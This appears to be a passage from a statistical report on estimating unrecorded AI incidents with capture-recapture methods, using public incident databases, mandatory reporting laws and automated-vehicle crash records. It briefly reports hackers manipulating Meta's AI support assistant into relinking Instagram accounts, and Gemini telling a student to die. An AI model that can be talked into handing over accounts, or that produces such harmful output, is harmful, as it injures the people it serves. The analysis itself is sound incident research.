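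The model's classes also do not always match the ones an analyst has in mind. When Smith and colleagues used four ethnic groups but only two classes, the smaller class grew to 23.8 percent of the population and mixed Māori with Pacific people. Using four classes separated them, but theory does not guarantee a unique solution for a model this large. Smith and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm from many different starting values. Some runs failed or stopped at a worse solution, but the best solution was always the same. Without the census, they could estimate only three classes, one of which combined everyone with a Pacific ethnicity, including those who were also Māori, so there was no estimate for Māori as a whole.

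When latent classes describe who gets onto the lists, misreading a class can badly distort the population estimate. Van der Heijden and Smith (2020), in *On estimating the size of overcoverage with the latent class model*, criticise a proposal to use latent classes to remove entries that don't belong in a population. In the proposal's simulated example, 600,000 people each have a 70 to 86 percent chance of being in each of four registers, and 400,000 have a 20 to 29 percent chance. The proposal treats the second group as erroneous entries, which makes the population 600,000. But the fitted probabilities would be the same if the second group were real residents who are hard to reach, which would make the population a million.

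Van der Heijden and Smith expect real registers to contain both sorts of people, mixed in one class. Letting the registers depend on each other within classes would make the model more realistic, but the standard model for four registers has only five degrees of freedom, and each added dependence uses some of them. An analyst trying to separate false allegations from obscure but real AI incidents would have the same difficulty.

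### Short paths with three lists

The short-path test in section 2 was for two lists that are independent within strata. With three lists, a model can also contain direct links between lists, provided that there is no three-way dependence. The missing cell then follows from setting the odds ratio between A and B inside C equal to the one outside it:

missing cell = (in all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

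In their article on the Dutch registers, van der Heijden and colleagues consider four models for three lists and one covariate, X:

| Model | Can X be dropped without changing the total? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M15: [AX][AB][BC] | Yes | X is linked only to A, so no path runs through it |
| M16: [ABX][BCX] | No | A–X–C is a short path, since A and C have no direct link |
| M17: [ABX][BC][AC] | Yes | A–X–B has a shortcut, the direct link between A and B |
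| Maximal: [ABX][ACX][BCX] | No | Mixing the strata creates three-way dependence |

M17 differs most from the two-list case. The coverage of both A and B varies with X, so X would be active if they were the only lists. In M17, dropping X only adds to the dependence between A and B, which the model already has a term for. C's coverage depends on whether a case is in A or B but not on X, so the estimate for the missing cell in each stratum is the number of cases found only in C times a factor that is the same in every stratum. The strata then add up to the undivided estimate, as they did for [AX][B].

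Dropping X from the maximal model violates the condition from Asmussen and Edwards in section 2, that the neighbours of a dropped variable must share a bracket. X is linked to all three lists, and no single bracket contains all three. Checking only the paths would miss this, because the lists are directly linked to one another, so every path through X has a shortcut and X looks passive. With three or more lists it is safer to check the brackets as well as the paths.

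Section 4's three-list example, with 500 incidents that are hard to find and 500 that are easy to find, shows how much this can matter. Suppose now that a covariate records which group an incident belongs to:

| Chance of being in each list | In all three | In each pair only | In each single list only | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 60% | 108 | 72 | 48 | 32 |
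| All incidents, undivided | 112 | 88 | 112 | 231 |

The strata add up to 288 missing incidents, which is correct. Without the covariate, the formula gives 231, so the estimated total falls from 1,000 to 943, even though the model allows every pair of lists to be dependent. The third list still helps a good deal, since the estimated total would be 800 with only A and B and no covariate.

### Lists that leave out part of the population

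The birth register omits almost everyone over 14 by design. Zwane, van der Pal-de Bruin and van der Heijden (2004), in *The multiple-record systems estimator when registrations refer to different but overlapping populations*, had worked out when an analyst can ignore such gaps. Van der Heijden and colleagues restate the answer in terms of paths. The characteristic that decides who is left out is a covariate, whether or not anyone has recorded it. If it lies on no short path between lists, the analyst can treat the partial list as if it covered everybody, and the estimated total will be the same. (With three or more lists, the bracket condition applies here too.)

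In the example from Section 2, list A covers a whole country and list B covers only the north. Zwane and colleagues proved that the two-list formula is unbiased in this case if A covers both regions equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the north has 600 cases and the south has 400, that A catches half of the cases in each region, and that B catches 40 percent of those in the north. A then has 500 cases, B has 240, and they share 120. The formula gives 500 × 240 / 120 = 1,000, which is the correct total even though B has no cases from the south.

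If A caught only a quarter of the cases in the south, it would hold 400 cases and the estimate would be 800. Nobody could detect the problem from the counts, because no second list covers the south.

In another example from Zwane and colleagues, list A covers the south and the middle of a country, and list B covers the middle and the north. Region is now linked to both lists and lies on a short path. If each region has 400 cases and each list catches half of the cases where it operates, each list has 400 cases, but only 100 are on both, all from the middle. The formula gives a total of 1,600 cases instead of the true 1,200.

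Zwane and colleagues' remedy is to keep region in the model and treat the absent list as missing data. In the middle region, A holds 100 of B's 200 cases, or half. If A covers the south equally well, its 200 cases there represent 400, and the same reasoning for B gives 400 in the north. The total is then correct, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check in the south or the north. *Nowcasting in triple-system estimation* (2024) applies the same idea to time. It treats lists that have not yet arrived for the latest date as missing data and examines when this gives a sound preliminary estimate.

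In New Zealand, age is the covariate that affects who is left out. It is linked to both the birth register and the education register, which leaves out younger children and many older adults. If age were linked only to the birth register, it could be ignored, as in M15. Because it is linked to both, van der Heijden and colleagues conclude that it can be ignored only if the model includes a direct link between births and education, as M17 does between A and B. Removing that link to simplify the model would make age an active covariate again, with no age variable available to include.

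The argument also requires the census and the health register to cover all ages about equally well. If the census missed more young adults than other people, age would be linked to three registers, and direct links between pairs would not be enough, as the maximal model shows. The effect on New Zealand's total is probably small, because only an estimated half a percent of the population is missing. The error could be much larger with lists that cover a small part of the population.

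Smith and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by keeping older people in the birth register and treating their ethnicity as missing. This applies to more than 1.5 million people in 2013. If the model's structure and parameters are held fixed, it should not matter whether a person is absent from a register or present without an ethnicity. Smith and colleagues tested this by recoding everyone without an ethnicity as absent and fitting the models again. The overall pattern stayed the same, but some estimates changed, and they have not yet explained why. Recoding people as absent lowers a register's apparent coverage, which may be part of the reason.

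## Three public AI incident databases: sector, model version and user type

Three databases collect AI incidents from around the world: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). They are the obvious lists for a capture-recapture estimate because they are public and researchers have already matched their records. However, the published results omit the number the estimate depends on most, and the databases meet few of the assumptions in section 1.

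### How incidents get into the databases

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIID or AIAAIC, and editors review submissions before publishing them. AIM is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Ledford's *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025) adds that algorithms also classify the harms, and that each entry takes its headline and summary from the news source with the most web traffic.

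*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. These 9,705 entries represent fewer than 9,705 incidents because the study did not remove duplicates across databases.

The databases also define incidents differently. The AIID accepts allegations and near harm (section 1), and AIM includes hazards. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition, which covers sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. AIAAIC also collects controversies. One entry is about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, and Agarwal and Nene say it does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

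AIAAIC's definition of an incident excludes events that never become public. An estimate that used this definition could cover only public events that the editors had overlooked.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
| Scope | Alleged harm and near harm | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and hazards |
| Who or what selects entries | Editors | Editors | Software |
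| Date of an entry | The event or the earliest harm | When it occurred, often only the month or year | Publication of the news report |
| Sector | Optional classification | Standard field | Industry |
| People affected | Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Harms, but not the parties | Affected stakeholders |

### 9,001 incidents and an unpublished overlap

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues matched the records of all three databases for *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with companies' securities filings. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. They merged any AIM record that duplicated an AIID or AIAAIC incident into that incident, so the 6,129 should be incidents that only AIM holds.

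The article does not report how many of the other 2,872 are also in AIM, or how many the AIID and AIAAIC share. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate an estimate from the published figures. Suppose we treat the AIID and AIAAIC as a single list and call its overlap with AIM m. AIM then holds 6,129 + m incidents, and the two-list formula gives:

N = 2,872 × (6,129 + m) / m

The overlaps in this table are invented, but the other figures are real:

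| Overlap with AIM (m) | Estimated missing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52,546 | 61,547 |
| 500 | 29,076 | 38,077 |
| 1,000 | 11,473 | 20,474 |
| 2,000 | 2,672 | 11,673 |

All four rows are consistent with the published counts, so the total could be anywhere from slightly more than the 9,001 on file to many times that number, even if the lists are independent.

Allmendinger and colleagues have released their dataset, DISC, which is the place to look for the overlap between the databases. Ideally, an analyst would count the incidents in each of the seven possible combinations of the three databases. A model could then let any two databases depend on each other, and the analyst could see how the estimate changes as these dependencies are added or removed. Merging the AIID and AIAAIC into one list leaves only three counts, so the analyst has to assume that the two remaining lists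 are independent.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate records about AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports, and had 487 after merging duplicates. They write that the duplicates cannot be used to infer how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and were not random samples.

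This claim is a little too strong, since capture-recapture uses duplicates for that purpose and does not need random samples. The method does need a defensible assumption about how the sources depend on each other, and Kumar and colleagues have good reason for doubt on that point. In their main analysis, 75 of 336 records came first from a single website, and the ten largest websites supplied about half. If several databases follow the same few websites, their overlap mostly reflects what those websites published.

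### Matches that the rules miss

Allmendinger and colleagues joined records immediately if they shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article. For most other pairs, a language model compared the two records only if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words. They told the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because deleting an incident through a wrong match is worse than leaving a duplicate.

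That is a sensible rule for comparing incidents with company filings, but it suits capture-recapture badly. If linkage finds only a share s of the true matches, the estimate is 1/s times what it should be. Missing a fifth of the matches therefore makes it 25 percent too high:

1 / 0.8 = 1.25

In the table's row with an overlap of 1,000, a missed match adds one duplicate to the incidents on file but raises the estimated total by about 20.

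The 45-day limit probably loses some matches too. The AIID's editors date an incident by the event where they can, as Atherton and McGregor recommend, whereas AIM uses the date of the news report. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the listing date was a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of them. Two records of the same incident, one dated by the harm and the other by a later report, could therefore easily be more than 45 days apart. A shared article would still group them, and a later step re-examines some pairs of groups that the first sorting may have separated, so it is hard to say how many matches the limit loses.

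An analyst could estimate how many matches were missed by taking a random sample of the incidents that appear only in AIM and searching the other two databases for each one by hand. If 5 percent of the sample had a counterpart, that would suggest about 306 missed matches in total. Adding them would raise the overlap from 1,000 to 1,306 and lower the estimated total from 20,474 to 15,677. A few days of checking would probably improve the estimate more than any choice of statistical model.

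The analyst would also have to apply the same definition of an incident to all three databases. Allmendinger and colleagues removed AIM events that caused no harm, but only if neither of the other databases listed them. A near miss therefore stays in the data if the AIID lists it, but not if only AIM does. Their codebook has a label for incidents in which nobody was harmed, which the analyst could use to remove these cases from all three databases.

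### Dependence through the news

All three databases rely on news reports, so an incident that attracts more coverage is more likely to appear in each. Some of the overlap also comes from copying. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. Copying may also go the other way, because joining records by their AIID identifier works only if records outside the AIID mention it.

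Even 25 copied incidents can lower the estimate noticeably. AIAAIC held 905 incidents at the time, and the AIID held 657. If the two databases shared 200 (an invented number), the two-list formula would give 905 × 657 / 200 = 2,973. If the 25 incidents would not otherwise have reached the AIID, the estimate without them would be 905 × 632 / 175 = 3,268. Copying would have made the estimate 9 percent too low.

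Seven submitters accounted for 70 percent of the AIID's incidents in May 2024. One was AIAAIC, and another was a group of anonymous contributors. The Guardian was the most common source, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. If AIAAIC's editors read the same outlets, the two databases will overlap more than independent lists would.

Section 4 suggested that an estimate could be reported as a minimum if inclusion in one list never makes inclusion in another less likely. That is risky here because shared news sources and copying make the estimate too low, missed matches make it too high, and nobody has measured which error is larger. An analyst could reasonably claim that there were "at least" so many incidents only after fixing the linkage.

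An incident that no journalist or other public source reports cannot appear in any of the databases. No covariate or model can recover such incidents from these lists, so at best the estimate would cover only incidents that had some chance of being publicly reported. Those are a tiny share of some harms, such as the chatbot conversations about self-harm in section 1.

A list from a source other than the news would help more than a fourth database of news stories. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he wanted companies and governments to share incidents too when he founded the AIID, but this has not happened as he hoped. Companies worry that a written record of harm could be used against them in court. Many keep user complaints and bug reports, which could serve as such a list if outsiders had access to them.

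Securities filings are public, but they contain few incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents for which they could compare a company's filings before and after the incident. The companies had reported only 33 of them. With an overlap of 33, chance alone could move a two-list estimate by about a third in either direction.

### Entries that stand for many harms

A single entry may describe one event or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each AIID entry that matched their question about self-harm. The two entries for 2024 represented two cases, while the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from a few entries that summarised a wider problem, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

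Capture-recapture would count each of these entries as one incident. The analyst could not calculate the number of missing harms by multiplying the estimated number of missing incidents by the average harms per entry, because one summary entry would determine most of that average.

The databases' editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate one. If one database had a single entry and another had a hundred, 99 of them would look like incidents missing from the first.

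Allmendinger and colleagues try to prevent this by counting a continuing episode and any later lawsuits, fines and investigations as one incident. But a lawsuit often begins more than 45 days after the harm. If AIM has a separate entry for the lawsuit that shares no article with the original record, the matching rules may not link the two.

Paeth and colleagues describe an AIID proposal to treat an incident as a "variant" of one already on file if both have the same causes, system and kind of harm. This saves editors from writing thousands of nearly identical entries, but it also means that the first person harmed by a faulty chatbot may have a fair chance of appearing as an incident and the thousandth almost none. It would therefore make more sense to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of distinct failures, and other methods to estimate the number of people harmed.

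### Sector

To break down the total by sector, an analyst needs the sector of every recorded incident. AIAAIC has a standard field for it. The AIID includes sector in an optional classification by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but Paeth and colleagues report that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had this classification.

If the analyst used only AIAAIC's sector labels, adding sector as a covariate could split the estimated total by sector but not change the total, because only one list would record sector (section 3).

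Allmendinger and colleagues avoid the problem by recoding every incident from its records and linked articles. Their 47 categories describe what the system was used for, not what kind of system it was. For example, fake citations in a court filing belong under the administration of justice even if a general-purpose chatbot produced them. Since the same rules apply to every incident, an analyst could use these labels to test whether sector is active or passive.

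Sector is probably an active covariate, because all three databases draw on the same press. If journalists follow cars more closely than hospitals, each database will hold a larger share of the car incidents than of the hospital incidents. Sector is then linked to all three lists, and section 5 showed that such a covariate can change the estimated total even when the model links every pair of lists directly.

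The effect can be large when coverage is low. In an invented example, there are 1,000 car incidents and 4,000 health incidents, and two independent lists each hold 40 percent of the car incidents and 10 percent of the health incidents. Each list has 800 incidents and they share 200, so applying the formula to all incidents together gives 3,200. Splitting by sector gives the correct total of 5,000. The two lists combined contain 640 car incidents and 760 health incidents, even though health incidents are four times as common.

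The databases' figures are consistent with this. In May 2024, media, entertainment, sports and the arts accounted for 21 percent of AIAAIC's incidents and the car industry for almost 10 percent, while health care was not among the top seven sectors. Tesla was the most common deployer in the AIID. The counts alone cannot show whether the press covers these sectors more closely or they really have more incidents.

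A better test is to use common labels to calculate, for each sector, what share of AIM's incidents are also in the AIID, and vice versa. Ledford found 600 incidents in AIM that affected American workers between January 2023 and August 2024, but only 57 labour-related incidents in the whole AIID. This tenfold gap is weak evidence about coverage, because 35 percent of the AIM incidents concerned future threats, which Ledford excluded from the AIID count.

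Press interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. AIM's method has changed too, since the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate procedure for entries from before November 2024. These changes are reasons to split by year as well as by sector, but 47 categories and 11 calendar years make 517 strata, and an overlap of 1,000 would average about two shared incidents per stratum. The data could probably support at most a handful of broad sectors and two or three periods.

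### Model version

In Agarwal and Nene's comparison, neither the AIID nor AIAAIC has a field for the model version. AIAAIC records the system's name, which may include the version. The DISC incident codebook also lacks a version field. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to capture technical detail, but they describe the system by its attack surface, autonomy, capabilities, target and vendor, not by its version.

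The version is probably not often known, but someone would have to read the articles to find out. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details needed to distinguish the accidents. The organisation using a system may not know the version either, because providers can change a system without notifying the companies that deploy it, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out.

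An analyst might try to infer the model version from the incident's date. This requires the date the harm began, which Allmendinger and colleagues found for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For the rest, they used the date a database listed for the incident, which can be much too late.

Suppose a company replaces its model every 180 days and incidents begin at random times within that period. A listing date that is 117 days late has a 65 percent chance (117 / 180) of falling in the life of a later version, and one that is 485 days late always does. Given the median and quartiles of the delays, the listing date would point to the wrong version for at least 42 percent of incidents.

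In *Whose Risks Count?*, delays of this size affect the results. When Allmendinger and colleagues dated every incident by its listing, 106 more incidents appeared to have begun after the company had disclosed that type of risk. A model release divides time in the same way as a company filing, so dating incidents by their listing would also assign some to the wrong model version.

When the AIID and AIM give different dates for the same incident, those dates can also imply different model versions. If the analyst then required matching records to have the same version, they would lose true matches and the estimate would rise. Using the AIID's version where there is one and AIM's otherwise would cause the problem with merged labels described in section 5.

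Late recording also makes new versions look safer than old ones. If a version came out 117 days ago and the usual delays apply, about half of the incidents that began on its first day and will eventually reach a database are not there yet. Records of later incidents are even less complete. Every list covers the newest version badly, so version is linked to all of them and likely to be active. It would be safer to compare only versions the company withdrew at least 485 days ago, by which time about three quarters of the incidents that will ever be listed should be on file. However, regulators are usually more interested in the versions people are using now.

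### Deployer and user type

In April 2026, hackers began persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them reset the passwords and take over the accounts. The victims ranged from ordinary users to the retailer Sephora. The AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the assistant, while Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta.

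The disagreement comes from the definitions. The AIID's editor guide, quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), defines deployers as those responsible for the system when it is deployed in the real world. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. Their codebook treats an attacker who exploits someone else's system as a third party, although in everyday language the hackers were users of the assistant.

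If the analyst separated incidents whose only deployer was a company from those with an individual among the deployers, the two sets of labels would put this incident in different groups. Using the deployer as a stand-in for the type of user would also be a mistake. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded no deployer for the incident in which Google's Gemini told a student to die, because the student was using the chatbot privately. They recorded researchers as the deployer for an incident in which those researchers tested speech recognition systems for racial disparities.

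Other available labels describe who was harmed. Richards and colleagues sorted the 962 incidents then in the AIID by whether they harmed users, employees, organisations, well-known people or several other groups. These categories are useful but don't identify the type of user, since many people harmed by AI, such as pedestrians or the victims of deepfakes, never use it. *Why We Need to Know More* lists "nature of end user" among the AIID's fields, which is closer to what the analyst needs, but classification is optional and the field is of little use for incidents that nobody has classified.

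Even with a single definition, coders do not always agree on who the deployer is. Allmendinger and colleagues had one language model code every incident and a second code a tenth of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. They call this agreement substantial to almost perfect, which is fair for most purposes, but capture-recapture is more sensitive to coding disagreements.

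In Section 4's constructed example, both lists covered consumer products better than health care. The undivided estimate was 834, and splitting by sector gave the true total of 1,000. If the covariate were user type instead, with the same counts, and each coder mislabeled 5 percent of incidents at random, two such coders would have a kappa of 0.75, in the middle of the range for deployers. Splitting by one coder's labels would then give a total of 921, losing about half of the improvement. This is because the group with poor coverage has only 20 incidents in both lists, and mislabeling 5 percent of the other group's 270 shared incidents would wrongly add 13.5 to that number.

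Real labelling errors are unlikely to be random, because an incident in several databases comes with more articles, which make the deployer easier to identify. If the analyst treated "unknown" as a separate category, it would contain too few incidents from the overlap, and the covariate would appear to be linked to every list. There are also many unknowns, as 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that involve malicious use name no company or other organisation responsible for the system.

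Filling in the missing values with the EM algorithm from section 3 would not solve this, because the algorithm assumes they are missing at random. People who make fraudulent deepfakes try to stay anonymous, so a deployer is often unknown because of who it is. The latent-class method from section 5 could in principle reconcile conflicting labels, but it requires several independent records of the same incident, and these records often come from the same news story. For now, an analyst who wants a breakdown by deployer could calculate it under both the AIID's definition and the AI Act's, and publish both results.

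## Mandatory reporting schemes that cover only some deployments

Reports that companies must file with a regulator could serve as a list to compare with the news-based databases in section 6. But each reporting law covers only certain companies or systems, and regulators publish few of the reports.

### Who has to report what

The table shows the main duties in Europe and the United States as of December 2026.

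| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon | Public access | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office, within 15 days | No duty to publish | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | No duty to publish | Yes |
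| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No duty to publish | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No duty to publish | From January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | Named vehicle makers and operators | Certain crashes with automation engaged | Federal road safety regulator, within five days or monthly | Monthly data files, partly redacted | Since 2021, current version since June 2025 |

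High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in hiring and in medical devices. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the original wording, which starts the 15-day reporting deadline when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these amendments also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so an analyst probably has no list of incidents reported under Article 73 to work with yet.

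Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two state laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They add that nobody has to combine the reports the EU receives under its two articles, and that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The two states' deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

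An outside analyst cannot match reports to a news database without access to the individual reports. Of the five schemes, only the crash-reporting order allows such matching, and only in part. Even if regulators published every report, the other four schemes would leave most deployments uncovered.

### A list that reaches only one group

In this invented example, 1,000 AI incidents occur in a year, 200 at frontier developers and 800 elsewhere. An official list includes 80 percent of the incidents at frontier developers and none of the others, so it holds 160. A news database holds 300, and the two lists are independent within each group. The table compares two ways the news database could have reached 300.

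| | News catches 30% of both groups | News catches 60% at frontier developers, 22.5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 48 | 96 |
| Official list only | 112 | 64 |
| News only, frontier developers | 12 | 24 |
| News only, elsewhere | 240 | 180 |
| Estimated missing, frontier developers | 28 | 16 |
| Estimated missing, elsewhere | 560 | 120 |
| True missing, elsewhere | 560 | 620 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 500 |

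In the first column, the two-list formula gives the correct total, 300 × 160 / 48 = 1,000. The gap in the official list does not bias this estimate because the news database covers both groups equally well (section 5). The breakdown is also correct. There are 112 incidents in the official list only and 48 in both lists, a ratio of about 2.33. Multiplying the news-only counts by this ratio gives estimates of 28 and 560 incidents missing from both lists.

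In the second column, the formula gives 300 × 160 / 96 = 500, half the true number. It estimates the news database's coverage only from incidents in the official list, which all happened at frontier developers, and then applies that 60 percent to all incidents.

Splitting the incidents by group gives the correct estimate for frontier developers, 120 × 160 / 96 = 200, but no estimate for the rest. The official list contains none of their incidents, so the formula becomes 180 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The covariate is active, but the analyst can use it only to find out which part of the total the data support, not to correct the total.

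The analyst also cannot test whether the split is needed. In the Dutch registers, comparing the population register's coverage of male and female suspects was a weak test because there were few suspects. Here the official list contains no incidents from outside the frontier developers, so the analyst cannot make that comparison, even with more data of the same kind.

The analyst can still estimate the number of incidents in the other group by assuming a value for the news database's coverage. If the database catches 10 percent of those incidents, the 180 on file imply a total of 1,800, and if it catches 60 percent, they imply 300. It seems reasonable to assume that journalists cover frontier developers at least as well as everyone else, because the incident databases strongly favour large companies. In that case, apart from chance error, the other group has at least 300 incidents and the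 overall total is at least 500. To get a better estimate, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the other deployments and see how many of their incidents had made the news.

Severity thresholds cause the same problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only the most serious incidents, and journalists probably report nearly all of those that become known. If a news database contained nine out of ten of these incidents, we couldn't infer that it contained the same share of ordinary ones.

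### Official lists that do not overlap, or overlap completely

Suppose the analyst has two official lists, one with 160 incidents at frontier developers and the other with 90 incidents involving medical devices, and no incident falls under both laws. The lists share nothing, so the two-list formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction from section 1 gives 161 × 91 − 1 = 14,650, but it would give the same number whether the true total was 500 or 500,000. If a news database covers both areas, the analyst can pair it with each official list and add the two estimates, though the sum still leaves out every incident that neither law covers.

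Legislators often create such gaps deliberately, to spare companies from reporting twice. Under the AI Act text reproduced in *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*, some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need only report breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. If one of their systems injures somebody, they report it to the regulator under the other law, so no injury from these systems appears on both regulators' lists.

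The state laws have the opposite problem because they cover nearly the same developers and incidents, and the same company files both reports. A developer that reports an incident to California will almost certainly report it to New York, and one that hides it will hide it from both. If 20 incidents happen and the companies report the same 12 to each state, the formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12 and misses the other 8. The complete overlap shows only that the companies reported consistently, not that they reported every incident. Article 55 covers many of the same companies, so adding the AI Office's list would probably not help much.

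### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Vehicle crashes are the most promising real case, because companies, police officers and journalists all record them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, runs the federal reporting scheme. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two types of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under some conditions. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

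Companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the order also covers crashes where a vehicle had to be towed, crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and some smaller ones.

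Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counts 1,493 separate crashes of automated driving systems since July 2021. The count depends on which crashes companies learn about, because they have to report only those of which they have "notice". NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that robotaxis generally transmit detailed data, but the maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts the company.

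### Under-reporting and how companies hear of crashes

The two Ford crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated show how haphazardly a manufacturer can learn of a crash. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when the investigators contacted it. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes as a safety issue. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* concludes that the completeness of the Level 2 data "cannot be assured" when automakers have no way to find out about crashes, and recommends that new cars notify their makers of crashes automatically.

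None of this measures how many crashes are missing. The best available figures are for police records and mostly involve human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that over half of all US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the federal list of automated-vehicle crashes.

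The Ford cases also reveal a direct link between the lists. NHTSA counts media reports as notice, so a news story can put a crash on the official list. Suppose there are 1,000 Level 2 crashes and journalists report 300 of them. The makers' own systems detect 400 crashes, independently of the news, and 120 of these are among the 300. The makers then read about the other 180 news stories and recognise half of them as reportable. The official list now has 490 crashes, of which 210 are also in the news:

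300 × 490 / 210 = 700

The estimate is 30 percent too low, and no sector or version label would correct it.

One field in the federal data might help. The form asks for the source of the company's information, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes data in which companies state how they first learned of each crash. An analyst could treat the 90 crashes that companies found through the news as missing from the official list, which gives 300 × 400 / 120 = 1,000. This correction is too large if the companies would have found some of those crashes later anyway, for example through an insurance claim. The analyst would still have two estimates that probably lie on either side of the right one, which the incident databases don't provide.

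### Have the records been linked?

Several studies use more than one source of crash records, but they pool or compare the sources without counting how many crashes appear in more than one. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) took driver-assistance crashes from the federal list and automated-driving crashes from California's. *AVOID* (2023) added news stories and social media posts to official reports to obtain more cases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the federal reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and Teoh and colleagues compared them with police records of human drivers in the same cities. Neither comparison required finding the automated vehicles' crashes in the police records.

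Linking would be hard with the public files. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) shows that linking can be difficult even when both files come from the same police reports. It tried to match 5,587 police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas to 5,889 coded records. The files have no common identifier, so the study used the date, time and road name, and it linked about 4,230 crashes. In almost a third of the matches it kept for analysis, the two times differed by one to five minutes.

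If every narrative really has a coded record, the two-list formula should return a total of 5,889. With the matches that the study found, it gives:

5,587 × 5,889 / 4,230 = 7,778

Because of the missed matches, the formula would add almost 1,900 fatal crashes that never happened.

The federal files contain less information than the Arkansas ones. NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco in the federal data for June 2025 to April 2026, or about 23 a month. Someone with a police report of a Waymo crash there would thus have about 23 candidates and would need the written description to tell them apart. Companies can have parts of that description redacted. Teoh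 and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read, and some were blank.

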